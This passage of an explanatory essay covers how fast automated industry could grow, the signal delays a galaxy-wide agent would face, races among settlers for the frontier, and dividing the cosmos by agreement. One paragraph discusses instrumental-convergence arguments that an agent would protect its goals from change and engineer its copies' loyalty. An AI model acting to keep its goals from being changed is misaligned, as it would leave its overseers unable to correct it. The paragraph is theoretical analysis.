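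Even if most civilizations stayed small, a single one that expanded would take over the Galaxy, as a reader's comment on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, points out. Expansion would also make a civilization safer, since one disaster is less likely to destroy a civilization spread over many stars. Ćirković mentions that efficient city-states might contain any would-be empire. To do so, they would need to watch the whole Galaxy and act in time, but Ćirković and Bradbury doubt that managing the Galaxy would ever be worthwhile, even to prevent stars from exploding.

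### How fast industry could grow on Earth

An agent that wanted to expand from Earth would first need industry that could grow without human workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
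2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. With today's physical technology and fully automated thinking, the whole system could double about once a year.
3. Very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows, and could eventually double in days or weeks.

The shortest estimates of doubling time rely on comparisons with living things, which copy themselves quickly from simple materials, and on the way manufacturing costs fall with experience. Nobody has yet built a self-copying factory, so even the one-year figure is untested.

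Yearly doubling would bring robot industry to the Earth's energy limits within decades. If it began with 1% of humanity's present power use, or 1.9 × 10¹¹ watts, about 16 doublings would bring it to 10¹⁶ watts, at which point its waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 6 degrees. This would take 16 years at one doubling a year, or about seven months at one every two weeks.

Solar-powered industry would run out of land slightly sooner. Panels that average 40 watts per square metre over day and night would have to cover 2.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres to provide 10¹⁶ watts, but the Earth has only about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land.

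Other bottlenecks could slow growth long before then. For industry to double every year, the supply of every essential input must also double, including copper, computer chips and power lines. If a new mine takes five years to open, robots that can build copies of themselves in a month will still have to wait for metal, unless they can recycle it or use a substitute. Governments could also refuse to let the factories expand. These obstacles might stretch the 16 years into many decades, but they would not lower the physical ceiling, and none of them would apply in the same way to machines mining lifeless planets.

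Once industry reached the energy limit on Earth, it could keep doubling only by moving into space. The Sun's output is about 35 doublings above 10¹⁶ watts, and industry could not keep doubling once it needed other stars.

### Thinking and acting across a galaxy

A very large agent would have to wait for its own messages. Sandberg measures this problem with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time for one step)

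A human brain is about 0.1 metres across, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second and each step takes about a thousandth of a second, so S is about 1. Human thought as a whole takes about a tenth of a second or more, so a mind that worked at human speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across if its signals travelled at the speed of light. If it worked a million times faster, it could be at most 30 metres across. A larger mind can contain more parts, but it has to think more slowly if they are all to work together.

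In the magazine Nautilus, the astronomer Gregory Laughlin applies this to even larger minds. A signal could cross a human brain about 2 trillion times in a lifetime. Even at the speed of light, a signal would need about 2 billion years to cross a brain as wide as Neptune's orbit that many times. (Laughlin says a brain the size of the Solar System would need more than the age of the universe, but that would require a much wider brain.) Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so a signal could have crossed it only about 130,000 times since the Galaxy formed.

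These delays do not rule out a galaxy-wide agent, but it could not think as a unit at anything like human speed. Sandberg notes that the human brain handles delays by leaving fast reactions to its lower levels, while slower levels step in when necessary. A galaxy-wide agent could work the same way, with each star system handling its own affairs and a few general policies spreading across the Galaxy over hundreds of thousands of years.

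Distant settlements would still have to face emergencies alone, because one that asked the far side of the Galaxy for advice would wait 200,000 years for an answer. To minds that thought a thousand times faster than humans, the wait would feel like 200 million years. In that time, the settlements might learn different things, redesign themselves and stop sharing the same goals.

An agent could try to keep distant settlements loyal by giving each one an exact copy of its goals and regularly correcting errors. Bostrom expects agents to protect their goals, because an agent that changed them would probably achieve less of what it now wants, and Gallow finds a similar tendency. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is correct, the settlements' intelligence alone would not keep them loyal,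 and the agent would have to engineer their loyalty deliberately.

Even perfect copies of an agent could conflict. They could work together if they all wanted as many forests as possible anywhere in the universe, but if each wanted resources for itself, they would be rivals from the moment they separated. An agent could therefore cause every reachable galaxy to be settled and still control very little of what happened there.

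### Races for the frontier

Rivals might expand faster than any of them wanted to. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argues that selection would eventually determine how settlers behave at the frontier. Settlers who move on soonest reach the next unclaimed stars first, so their descendants fill the frontier, whatever most people prefer.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that all settlers travel at half the speed of light between stars 10 light-years apart, so each journey takes 20 years. Hasty settlers spend 100 years at each star before their descendants move on, while patient settlers spend 10,000 years making careful use of it. The average speeds of the two groups, as fractions of the speed of light, are

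hasty: 10 / (20 + 100) = 0.083

patient: 10 / (20 + 10,000) = 0.001

After a million years, the hasty settlers could have gone 83,000 light-years and the patient ones only 1,000. Almost every newly reached star would belong to the hasty group, even if that group started with a single ship.

Ćirković describes the result as a front of industry around a largely exhausted region of space. He considers this almost a proof that expansion is absurd, and expects civilizations that foresee the danger to choose another path early in their history. But foresight alone does not end a race to expand, because a civilization that holds back while others expand loses the frontier to them. Once the ships have left, the settlers are too far apart to negotiate quickly. Agreement would be easiest before the first launch, while everyone involved still lives around one star.

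A single agent that controlled every launch could avoid the race by building the same restrictions into all its probes. It could then expand slowly and waste less, which might leave more usable energy in total than competition would. Competition therefore makes rapid expansion more likely but could reduce what intelligent beings eventually achieve with the matter they reach.

Groups with different goals might also divide the universe by agreement. *What kinds of grand futures are there?* suggests that people who wanted a quiet life could keep the Earth while others settled space. Groups that cared about the near future could have the universe while the stars were shining, and more patient groups could have it afterwards. The second agreement would be hard to enforce, because the patient groups would have to trust the others for trillions of years to leave enough matter and energy behind.
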